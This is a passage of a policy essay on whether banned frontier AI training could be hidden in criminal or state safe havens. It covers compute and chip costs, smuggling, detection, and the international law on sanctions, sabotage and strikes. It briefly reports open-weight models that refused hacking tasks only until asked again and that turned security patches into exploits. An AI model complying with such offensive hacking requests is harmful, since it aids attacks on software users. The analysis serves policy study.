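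Nobody could spread an ordinary large training run across thousands of Malaysian houses, as miners spread their machines, because household internet connections are too slow. The chips all work on the same model, and after each round of arithmetic, which typically takes seconds, they have to combine their changes before starting the next. If the model has 10 billion adjustable numbers, each stored in two bytes, a full set of changes is 20 gigabytes. A data-centre link that carries 400 gigabits a second can send that in 0.4 seconds, while a household connection of 100 megabits a second needs about 27 minutes. A twelve-day run with five-second rounds has some 200,000 rounds, so it would take more than ten years over household connections. Researchers can reduce the delay by having groups of chips combine their changes less often, so distance makes training harder rather than impossible.

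AI chips also cost far more than mining machines. The machine on the Sukhumi balcony cost about $1,500, while an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. Electricity is therefore a small part of the cost of training, and a developer would have little reason to steal it. Investigators would lose electricity theft as a clue, which has been one of their best against miners.

| What led investigators to mines | Example | Would it reveal an AI cluster that pays its bills? |
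|---|---|---|
| Power missing from meter records | Malaysia | No |
| High power use at a supposedly empty building | Iran | Yes, unless it passes for a factory or an ordinary data centre |
| Voltage drops and damaged appliances | Iran, northern Kosovo | Only if the local grid is weak |
| Heat and noise | Malaysia | Possibly, though ordinary data centres produce both |
| Tips from the public | Iran, Kosovo | Yes, if someone knows what the chips are doing |

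Iran International describes an electrical fault involving 108 mining machines in an abandoned factory, and Euronews Albania's *Police confiscate cryptocurrency production equipment in Zubin Potok* describes one involving eleven in a house. A thousand H100s would draw somewhat over a megawatt, about as much as 400 mining machines. A local engineer might well notice that load, but it would be too small to stand out in national figures for a country like Iran, where unlicensed mining uses more than a thousand times as much power.

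Nobody has counted how many illegal mines survived because of protection rather than concealment. Miners in Malaysia seem mostly to have hidden, and those in China at least disguised their connections. In Abkhazia the main obstacle to enforcement was often a lack of will to punish the owners, and in Iran it may have been the owners' guns. A training cluster in one building would be harder to hide than a thousand scattered machines, so its owners would need protection more. Better sensors would help less if the officials who received the readings were protecting the owners.

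Most of the useful evidence reaches people in the host country first. The utility has records of electricity use, and neighbours complain to the local police. A weak but willing government could give foreign experts the utility's records even if it could not raid the site. A complicit government could withhold them, although governments also have legitimate security reasons to keep details of their grids private.

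Even a willing government might search less hard for AI chips than for cryptocurrency mines. Iran, Abkhazia and Kosovo pursued miners while their citizens were suffering power cuts, and Malaysia did so while it was losing money. A training run whose operators paid for its electricity would do no obvious harm to anyone nearby. It would also leave less time to correct mistakes. The Cambridge data wrongly showed no mining in China for two months, about five times as long as the twelve-day run would need.

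## Could a frontier AI model be trained in a criminal safe haven?

A criminal safe haven could probably host a training run large enough to break the proposed ban, but not one as large as the runs that produced today's best models. The largest known run used about 500 times as much computation as the ban would allow. Few criminals could pay for the chips needed for a run of that size or find the electricity to power them.

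### Why havens suit scams better than training

Scam gangs do well in havens partly because they own little that is expensive or hard to move. The Karen militia could escort its tenants from Shwe Kokko to another border town by road, and in the Philippines some operators carried on from rented flats. But an AI developer has to spend heavily on machines before earning anything, and a thousand H100s cost about $31 million.

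The chips also have to come from abroad. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, according to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). The chips need power day and night. Developers regularly save a copy of the half-trained model, so a blackout doesn't ruin a training run, but it erases the work done since the last copy and leaves the chips idle until the power returns.

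The developer would also have to trust whoever controlled the territory. A militia gains little by seizing a scam gang's phones, but it could resell AI chips. A thousand H100s would fetch about $50 million at smugglers' prices, roughly half of what USIP thought the Karen militia earned from Shwe Kokko in a year. The chips also hold their value well. Although the H100 came out in 2022, its rental price rose 22 per cent in the month to 7 September 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* ("AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's older H100 scarce, rents up 22%"). A militia that robbed one tenant would frighten the others, so it might prefer to charge a high rent, but the developer would have no court to turn to if the militia later seized the chips.

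Finding skilled staff would also be difficult. Gangs force trafficked people to send messages to strangers, but an engineer forced to train a model could secretly sabotage it. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, and most of them can earn a good living legally. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that even a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme unnoticed. He also warns that limits on human researchers will matter much less if AI systems can do the research themselves.

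### Free models as a substitute

Most criminals do not need to train a model because they can download one. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model privately and alter it.

These models are not far behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in hacking, at six to seven months in October, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

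*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AISI, found that the best open models did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it, though neither faced active defenders. A run cost roughly $85 with the closed model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

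The models' safeguards did little to prevent misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, sometimes refused a task but complied when the testers asked again. In a separate evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A ransomware group would get far more from spending a few thousand dollars on an existing model than from spending millions to train its own.

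Criminals can also rent a strong model or steal one. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, it cost $2 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $10 per million output tokens (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a thief could carry a closed model of similar size on a portable drive. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A haven is therefore a much better place to use a dangerous model than to train one. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, barely enough to run a one-terabyte model.

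But a ban would weaken this argument. Free models get better every few months because their developers keep training new ones, which a ban would forbid. A gang that wanted something better than the last legal model would then have to train it or buy it from someone who had. Whoever succeeded would own a model that nobody else could lawfully make, so the ban would create a reason to train in a haven. Ordinary criminals might still not bother, but a developer who thought the ban was a mistake or an investor who saw a chance to get ahead might try.

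### What a training run costs

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a well-run cluster might get only 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical speed in the 16-bit format, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second from each chip. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take one chip 2.5 billion seconds, or about 694,000 hours. A thousand chips would finish in 29 days.

Training time depends heavily on the engineers' skill. A skilled team using the faster 8-bit format could finish in twelve days. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that two Chinese companies, using a version of the chip with slower connections, got only 15 to 35 per cent of the theoretical speed during the main stage of training. At those rates a thousand chips would take 33 to 78 days.

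The table compares a training run at the proposed limit with one the size of Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | At the proposed limit | The size of Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Work for H100s | 694,000 chip-hours | 347 million chip-hours |
| Chips and time | 1,000 for 29 days | 100,000 for 145 days |
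| Power | 1.4 megawatts | 140 megawatts |
| Rent at $2.74 per chip-hour | $1.9 million | $950 million |
| Buying the chips at $31,000 each | $31 million | $3.1 billion |

The power figures assume that each H100 draws its maximum of 700 watts and that the rest of the server, the network and the cooling together use another 700 watts per H100.

H100 rents have risen quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. At $2 an hour, a typical price between those dates, a run at the limit would have cost $1.4 million. The table uses $2.74 an hour, the transaction price in mid-October 2026, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At advertised prices at the time, about $3.53 an hour, the run would cost $2.5 million.

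Developers also spend a lot on computation before the final run, testing ideas at smaller scale and preparing data. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for only 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12 per cent and 23 per cent. If the same proportions applied to a run at the proposed limit, renting the computing power for the whole project would cost between $8 million and $20 million. A group that followed published methods could skip many of the experiments.

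Rental prices are a poor guide to the cost of training in a haven, because every large cloud provider would have inspectors under the ban, so a secret developer would have to buy the chips. Even so, a large syndicate could afford $31 million. That is less than a third of the income that Gray and colleagues traced to Conti and its predecessor, and about half of what one Prince Group shell company allegedly sent to a bitcoin mining business in five months.

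Starting with someone else's model would take less computation. The MIRI draft limits such further training to 10^23 FLOP, which a hundred chips could reach in 29 days at the same 40 per cent efficiency. They would probably take longer, because much of the recent improvement in AI comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and this uses chips less efficiently. Under Denain and Wu's main assumption of 5 to 20 per cent efficiency, a hundred chips would need between two and eight months.

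### How far away the frontier is

The table probably understates today's largest training runs, because most developers keep the size of theirs secret. A leading model of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, according to a guess in the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. Training it would take 100,000 H100s more than a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent efficiency, it would exceed the proposed legal limit in half an hour.

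The need for secrecy limits the size of a hidden cluster as much as money does. Intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents from abroad. A cluster just below that size would take four years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, but it could reach 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed limit, in a month.

The budgets of smaller companies give some reason to think that criminals could compete. Z.ai spent only $216 million on computing for research in the year to mid-2025, including perhaps $27 million on final training runs. A year later it released GLM-5.2, the open model that came within months of the frontier in the British tests. Its budget had probably grown by then, and unlike a group in hiding, it had advantages such as legal access to cloud computing and to rivals' models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic alone spent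 over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax together. But a rich syndicate could match what Z.ai spent, so the size of the largest runs doesn't prove that criminals could never get close.

A run just over the limit would be much less worrying today. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took four to five times as much computation. A group that spent $31 million to pass 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods would probably get a worse model than it could have downloaded for free, so it would break the law without creating a new danger. That would change if better methods made it possible to train a much more capable model with 10^24 FLOP.

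### How fast the requirement is falling

Scher and colleagues base their assumption of a threefold yearly fall on a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. That study covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Newer work mostly finds faster progress.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the computation needed to reach a given test score was falling. For each score level, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most gave about 60-fold. The author expected roughly a 20-fold fall over the following year, but thought anything from twofold to 200-fold was plausible.

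Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from February 2026, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. The range is wide partly because few models have public figures for both computation and ability. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computation. If the requirement kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall about 244 million-fold in a year, which is absurd. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against reading such a pair as a trend.

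These estimates may also be a poor guide to what would happen under a ban. Some of the savings come from *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability using 3 per cent of the computation. Distillation requires that somebody has already trained the larger model. A developer in a haven could distil the models that existed when the ban began, but there would be no newer ones to use.

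*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect slower progress. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computation in larger runs: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most savings depend on scale, a ban on large runs would also slow the fall in the computation that small runs need. However, none of the experiments exceeded 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about large runs rely on a long extrapolation.

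| Yearly fall in computation needed | Estimate from | Year when 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2033 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study used in the MIRI draft | 2031 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2028 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, highest average | 2027 |

The dates count from Grok 4's release in July 2025 and assume that progress continues at the same rate. With a threefold fall, a coalition would have more than five years before a warehouse of a thousand chips could do what the largest known run did in 2025, but with a tenfold fall it would have less than three. The safety of a fixed limit therefore depends heavily on a number that researchers cannot measure well. These are not dates for superintelligence, since nobody knows how much computation that would take, and the best open models are already better than Grok 4.

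The draft tries to stop this trend by banning the research behind it. Barnett warns that researchers could undermine such a ban by moving to states that are hard to monitor or refuse to cooperate. A haven would suit researchers better than it would suit a large cluster, because a research group, like Conti, consists mainly of people with salaries and computers. They would still need chips for experiments, but could start with a few.

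### Where the chips would come from

A ban would end legal sales to secret developers, so they would have to rely on smugglers. The closest precedent is China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The number could plausibly be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

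Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, reduced the total for allegations that might be false, and then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of 700,000. The similarity of the results is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about dealers and deals that nobody has seen.

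In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that was sending it to China. Police arrested one of Super Micro's founders in March 2026. The accused allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million of servers to China, and other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of the chips got there. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

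An order for a thousand chips would not be unusual in this market. One dealer told The New York Times in 2024 that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time from him, and another described a single order of 2,000. In three cases where Epoch AI lists the resale price, buyers paid about $50,000 a chip. At that price, the chips for a training run at the proposed limit would cost $50 million, and the chips for a run like Grok 4's would cost $5 billion.

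However, China is a much easier destination for smuggled chips than a scam compound, because selling them there is legal and many ordinary companies want them. Under the MIRI draft, China would help lead the coalition, so its dealers would lose their open market. New chips would be easier to control than old ones, because a few factories make nearly all of them. But Barnett notes that smuggled chips may have no formal records that investigators could use to trace them. If smugglers have moved 660,000 chips and the authorities later recovered 99 per cent, the remaining 6,600 would be enough for six clusters of a thousand chips each.

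### Three possible hosts

A militia enclave like Shwe Kokko could probably power a training run at the proposed limit. Compounds there switched to generators when Thailand cut off their electricity. A thousand chips would use about 970,000 kilowatt-hours in 29 days. A diesel generator produces roughly four kilowatt-hours per litre, so the developer would need about 240,000 litres, or eight large tanker loads. The fuel would cost far less than the chips. It would be harder to find engineers willing to live in a war zone and to keep the militia from taking the machines. The enclave could not power a run like Grok 4's, which would need more than twice the electricity that all of Karen State received in 2022.

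A captured state like Cambodia would be a better place for a cluster of a thousand chips, or perhaps several thousand. The developer could connect to the national grid, call the building an ordinary data centre, and pay a well-connected landlord to keep inspectors away. Such protection can end suddenly, as it did for Chen Zhi, but foreign pressure took twelve weeks to get him arrested, which is long enough to complete a training run at the proposed limit.

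Only a capable state that chose to help, such as Russia, could plausibly host a training run close to the frontier. Russia has a large power grid, skilled programmers and security services that could protect a site from criminals as well as from foreign police. Its main difficulty would be getting the chips. A hundred thousand H100s would equal about 15 per cent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Russia would also have to gather the chips in one place or connect several sites well enough to train a single model.

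Such a project could continue only if the government allowed it, even if the owners were criminals who took no orders from the government. A ransomware group can work from an office that few officials know about, but connecting 140 megawatts of computers to a national grid requires officials' help. The state could also cut the power at any time during the five months that the run would take.

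## Which responses to prohibited AI training in a haven would be legitimate?

Governments that discovered a prohibited training run could respond in many ways, from lending the host inspectors to bombing the building. Under international law, the mildest responses need no justification, but the harsher ones are normally illegal, so a state needs a recognised excuse to use them. Only some of those excuses depend on whether the host is at fault.

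| Response | Legal condition | Does it turn on complicity or incapacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Help to the host | The host's consent | Neither, though an unwilling host will not consent |
| Diplomacy | None | Neither |
| Lawful unfriendly acts, such as refusing to sell chips | No treaty promise to the contrary | Neither |
| Sanctions on persons | A domestic law, applied to property and borders that the state controls | Neither |
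| Countermeasures | A prior wrong by the host, and no force | Complicity |
| Cyber sabotage | Consent, or an excuse such as countermeasures or necessity | Depends on the excuse |
| Force | Consent, Security Council authorisation, or self-defence against an armed attack | Neither, except under a disputed doctrine that accepts both |

### Help, pressure and sanctions

A government can consent to foreign action on its own territory, and its consent removes most legal objections. It can ask for inspectors, for money to pay a police unit, or for foreign troops to raid a warehouse. It can even consent to foreign action in parts of the country it does not control. Somalia's transitional government, which was still fighting for control of the country, appears to have agreed to American air strikes on al-Qaida in 2007, as Deeks noted in *Unwilling or Unable* (2012).

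A formal request to close the site is worth making even if the host government will probably refuse, because some harsher responses are normally lawful only after that government has had a chance to act.

Lawyers call a lawful but unfriendly act *retorsion*, as when Albania broke off relations with Iran in 2022 over cyberattacks that it blamed on Iran. Against a haven for AI training, the most useful retorsion would be refusing to sell. MIRI, in a forum post about countries outside its proposed agreement, suggests denying them AI chips and chipmaking equipment and banning imports of their AI services. Under its proposal, countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would get technical help. States have no general duty to sell chips to anyone. But an import ban could break a trade agreement, and would then need an exception in that agreement or one of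 the excuses below.

Like the sanctions on Prince Group, sanctions on developers, investors and landlords don't depend on the host's conduct either. Freezing the host government's assets is a more serious step, which Hakmeh and colleagues treat as a countermeasure.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would otherwise break a state's obligations to another state, but is lawful because the other state broke the law first. For example, a state that had promised the host low tariffs could suspend that promise until the host closed the cluster. The purpose must be to make the wrongdoer stop, restore the earlier situation or repair the harm. The act must be proportionate to the injury and can never involve force, but it need not resemble the original wrong. The International Law Commission's Articles say the injured state should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate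 first, but they allow it to take urgent steps to protect its rights.

Legally, the difference between complicity and incapacity matters most for countermeasures, because they require a prior wrong. Other states may use them against a host that had a duty of reasonable effort and protected the developers, but not against one that met that duty and still could not stop the run. France and Switzerland have explicitly said that a failure of due diligence can justify countermeasures. A captured host will usually count as a wrongdoer too, because a police chief who uses his office to warn the developers legally acts for the state, even if he disobeys orders.

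Normally only an injured state may respond, and it is not obvious whom a training run injures, since nobody has lost anything yet. According to the Commission's commentary on its Articles, breaking a disarmament treaty injures every other party, because each party's restraint depends on the restraint of the rest. An AI prohibition works in much the same way, so every member could probably respond to a member that sheltered a run. A host that never joined would owe the members no such duty. A few states think countries can take countermeasures on behalf of other states or the whole international community, but Hakmeh and colleagues say customary law does not establish this.

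The United States and China, which would lead MIRI's coalition, also differ on countermeasures. The United States, Britain, Japan and several others have confirmed that the law on countermeasures applies to cyber operations. China, Brazil and Cuba are more cautious about this.

### Necessity

A state can plead *necessity*, under Article 25 of the Commission's Articles, without showing that anyone did wrong. The plea could therefore excuse action in a country whose government was blameless, or in one that never joined the treaty. But the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. The European Union, Japan and several European states accept that necessity can apply in cyberspace. The African Union (2024) reserved its view in a common position on how international law applies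 there.

A coalition would struggle to meet these conditions. In a 1997 ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but not if it is only possible. Few experts would call a catastrophe certain because someone had trained a model just above 10^24 FLOP. The coalition would also have to show that nothing else would work, which it could not do if the host was ready to let foreign police in.

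A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. This condition is a particular problem for the United States and China, because a secret developer would be using chips and methods that came largely from American and Chinese companies. The host's lawyers would surely argue that this was a substantial contribution.

Necessity is also a weak justification for force. States cannot use it to excuse breaking a peremptory norm, one of the few rules they may never set aside by agreement, and the African Union and many others count the ban on force among these rules.

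### Sabotage

MIRI's forum post describes pressure that escalates from sanctions to cyber interdiction and then to seizing or disabling hardware. It cites the precedent of Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged. Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010.

States disagree about when hacking into another country breaks the law. The African Union considers any unauthorised access to computers on foreign territory unlawful, even if it is harmless. It also rejects law enforcement by one state on another's territory, even against crime that comes from there. Before this, most states that had expressed a view, including the United States and Germany, thought a minor intrusion was unlawful only if it caused some harm, such as physical damage or a loss of function.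 Only France, Iran and Switzerland took the stricter view, according to Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024). The African Union has 55 members, so its statement greatly increased the number of states behind the stricter view.

The disagreement matters for spying on a suspected cluster, but much less for sabotaging one. An operation that stops a training run causes a loss of function, so it is unlawful on either view unless the attacker has the host's consent or an excuse. If the host is a complicit state that belongs to the treaty, the attacker could excuse the operation as a countermeasure. If the host is an incapable state that has refused consent, the only excuse without a Security Council resolution would be necessity.

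The legitimacy of a response also depends on its method. Deleting the saved copies of a half-trained model, or quietly corrupting its training data, would leave the building and the chips intact. Software that made a thousand chips overheat and burn would be closer to Stuxnet, which many lawyers regard as a use of force because it destroyed machines, and a use of force cannot be justified as a countermeasure. Deleting or corrupting data would also be safer for anyone inside the building, but it might be less effective, since the developers would still have the chips and could have a copy elsewhere.

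### Self-defence and the unwilling-or-unable doctrine

The UN Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. States generally agree that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if it causes death, injury or significant physical damage. A training run causes none of these. Some governments accept that a state may strike first, but only if an attack is about to happen, and the developers may not be planning one.

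Even after an armed attack, it is unclear whether the victim state may strike a private group in a country that did not send the group. Under the *unwilling-or-unable doctrine*, it may do so if the host country will not or cannot stop the group. Deeks, an American law professor and former State Department lawyer, found that governments repeatedly invoked the doctrine without explaining how to apply it. She reviewed two centuries of cases, going back to the old rules on neutral countries in wartime, and identified six factors for applying it.

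The victim state should first seek the host's consent or cooperation. It should consider how serious and imminent the threat is, ask the host to deal with the group, and allow a reasonable time for an answer. It should also fairly assess how much of the territory the host controls and how capable the host's forces are, and consider the means the host proposes to use and its past dealings with the victim state. The victim may skip the request if it has very strong reasons to think that the host is colluding with the group and would warn it. That appears to be why the United States did not tell Pakistan before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011.

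This doctrine permits the same action whether the host state is complicit or unable to stop the activity. The main difference is procedural, because a complicit host may lose its chance to respond.

Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, count at least ten countries that openly endorse the doctrine, including the United States, Israel, Turkey and Germany. The African Union disagrees, holding that a state may use force in self-defence against a private group's cyber operations only if they are attributable to a state. Some scholars call the doctrine the invention of a few powerful countries. Blum and Goldberg record that Opinio Juris' *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2011) criticised Deeks for not addressing International Court of Justice opinions that weigh against the doctrine. Deeks acknowledges a bias in her method, since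 she took her factors mostly from the explanations of states that had used force. Her cases are therefore better evidence of how those states justify using force than of whether other states accept the justification.

Russia's bombing of the Pankisi Gorge in 2002 shows how the doctrine can go wrong, because Georgia was a weak state that was already improving with foreign help. Chechen rebels were using the gorge, and Russia said that Georgia could not control it. Georgia replied that it had kept Russia informed in detail of its plans to restore order. American instructors had begun a programme to train and equip Georgia's forces that spring. The United States, which uses the doctrine itself, criticised the bombing, and some observers suspected that Russia was using the rebels as a pretext.

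The doctrine applies only when an armed attack has happened or is imminent, so even its supporters could not extend it to a prohibited training run. A coalition that bombed a data centre and cited the doctrine would be claiming a new exception to the ban on force.

### What Article XII would allow

Article XII of MIRI's draft claims something close to a new exception. Its first paragraph cites the right of self-defence and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. It then lets any party take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The target need not have joined the agreement. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

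Under the text, an action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state must publish a statement of what it is targeting and when it will stop, and must stop once the threat has gone. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources or changing a regime, and may not permanently occupy or annex territory.

Some of the limits on force are weaker than they look. The draft does not define "credible evidence", which sounds less demanding than the standard Deeks suggests might suit decisions about force, something like "clear and convincing evidence". The acting state should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which would include almost any twelve-day training run. States must minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".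 Since the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, it could in principle allow a strike on a gang training a model for fraud, though such a strike would be hard to call proportionate.

The Executive Council reviews each action, and can respond to an abuse by calling for sanctions or making the offender give up AI hardware. But the council's first members, the United States and China, are also the states most likely to carry out a strike. Either could block a finding against itself unless it had to recuse itself from the review. The host would have no vote, and the draft does not provide for compensating it.

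Article XII does not distinguish host states that are complicit in the training from those that are unable to stop it. Its test concerns the people doing the training, so a government that reported the cluster and asked for help would get no special protection. The requirements of necessity and last resort might protect it indirectly, because bombing a site is hard to justify as necessary if the government will let inspectors in.

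Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for putting these terms in writing. They expect that governments which understood the danger would act with or without permission, and they think clear terms would deter developers and restrain abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states take such action, but not that the law allows it. In all three, the target was a government's own programme, so they offer little evidence about action against private criminals in a country that cannot police its territory.

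### States outside the treaty

Parties to the draft would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. That promise would not bind a host that had not joined. States are legally equal and have no common legislature, so two of them cannot sign away a third's rights. An outside host could regard a strike on its data centre as an armed attack and claim the right to defend itself.

Members, by contrast, might be said to have consented in advance by ratifying Article XII. That argument is fairly strong for inspections but much weaker for an air strike that the government opposes when it happens. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over its large chip clusters or make them inoperable. Under the draft, it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards, though it could dispute that too.

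The Security Council can bind states outside a treaty, as it did with its resolution on terrorist havens. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea for a nuclear test, although North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the Council ordered every state to prevent prohibited training, a host outside the treaty that ignored the order would break the law, which would make countermeasures possible. The Council could also authorise force without having to find the host at fault.

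The UN Security Council would need to act before anyone found a cluster, since even its unusually quick resolution after the attacks of September 2001 took longer than a twelve-day training run. A coalition led by the United States and China would hold two of the five vetoes, but Russia could still block a resolution. The Council's record on hacking is not encouraging. According to Hakmeh and colleagues, it has never passed a resolution specifically about malicious cyber operations. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on North Korea that described the country's hacking in detail.

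### Should fault or danger decide?

Fault plays a limited role in current law. Whether it should play a larger one is both a legal and a moral question.

Ohlin (2022) argues in *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention* that intervening in an unwilling state needs a different justification from intervening in an unable one. A state that chooses not to stop terrorists is culpable, which helps to justify overriding its sovereignty, but a state that cannot stop them has done nothing to lose its rights. Ohlin considers whether an attack on a state that is unable to act might be a rare case in which both sides have a right to use force, one to enter and the other to resist.

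Applied to AI, this suggests that a coalition should reserve coercion for complicit hosts. A government that expects the same punishment whether or not it cooperates has less reason to report a cluster or train its police. Requiring an attacker to prove the host's fault also makes it harder to use a cluster in a warehouse as a pretext for pursuing unrelated disputes.

People who think only the danger should count can reply that a model is just as dangerous whether or not the country where it was trained is at fault. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the people it would kill include the host's own citizens. Sovereignty exists largely to protect those citizens, so it would be strange to let it prevent a response that would save them. Proving fault also takes months, and a complicit government can pretend to be helpless. On this view, a coalition should assess how dangerous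 the training run is and which responses would stop it, then choose the least harmful of them.

That reasoning is persuasive if the coalition's facts are right, but governments can be badly wrong about what a building is used for. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that US officials linked to chemical weapons and to bin Laden. The United States told the Security Council that it had repeatedly asked Sudan to stop sheltering his organisation. Serious doubts later emerged about the evidence on the factory. A secret AI cluster would be at least as hard to identify, because from outside it looks like any other data centre.

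A strike could also start a war, especially if the host had nuclear weapons or an ally that did. And it could kill people who had no say in it. If the chips were in a scam compound, hundreds of trafficked workers might be locked in the same buildings, and even the host's consent to a raid would not make their lives expendable. A rescue by ground troops or quiet sabotage of the computers would be far better for them than a bomb. Cutting the power might leave them in the dark with armed guards while generators kept the chips running.

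Someone who cares only about danger can accept all of this, since mistakes, wars and dead captives are dangers too. Once the coalition counts them, the danger-based view justifies less force than it first seems to. A training run at the proposed limit would currently produce a model no better than those people can already download, so the risks of bombing it would far outweigh the little harm prevented. A run near the frontier would be more worrying, but it would need the help of a capable state such as Russia, where the risk of escalation is highest. The two positions would conflict most if better training methods let someone in a weak state train a catastrophically dangerous model on a thousand chips, which is not yet possible.

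Blum and Goldberg would let a state act on the basis of danger, and would use fault to help decide who pays. They justify entering another country to stop an armed group by necessity, borrowing a rule from the Anglo-American law of private property. A sailor caught in a storm may tie up at a stranger's dock without permission, but must pay if the boat damages it. Similarly, a threatened state could act in a country that was unable to stop the group, but would owe compensation for the damage, apart from harm to legitimate targets. It might also owe something for violating the country's sovereignty. This is contested as an account of present law, but it has much to recommend it as a design for an AI treaty, because an innocent government would have less to fear from reporting a cluster, and a coalition that had to pay for its mistakes might make fewer of them.

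### The same cluster in three states

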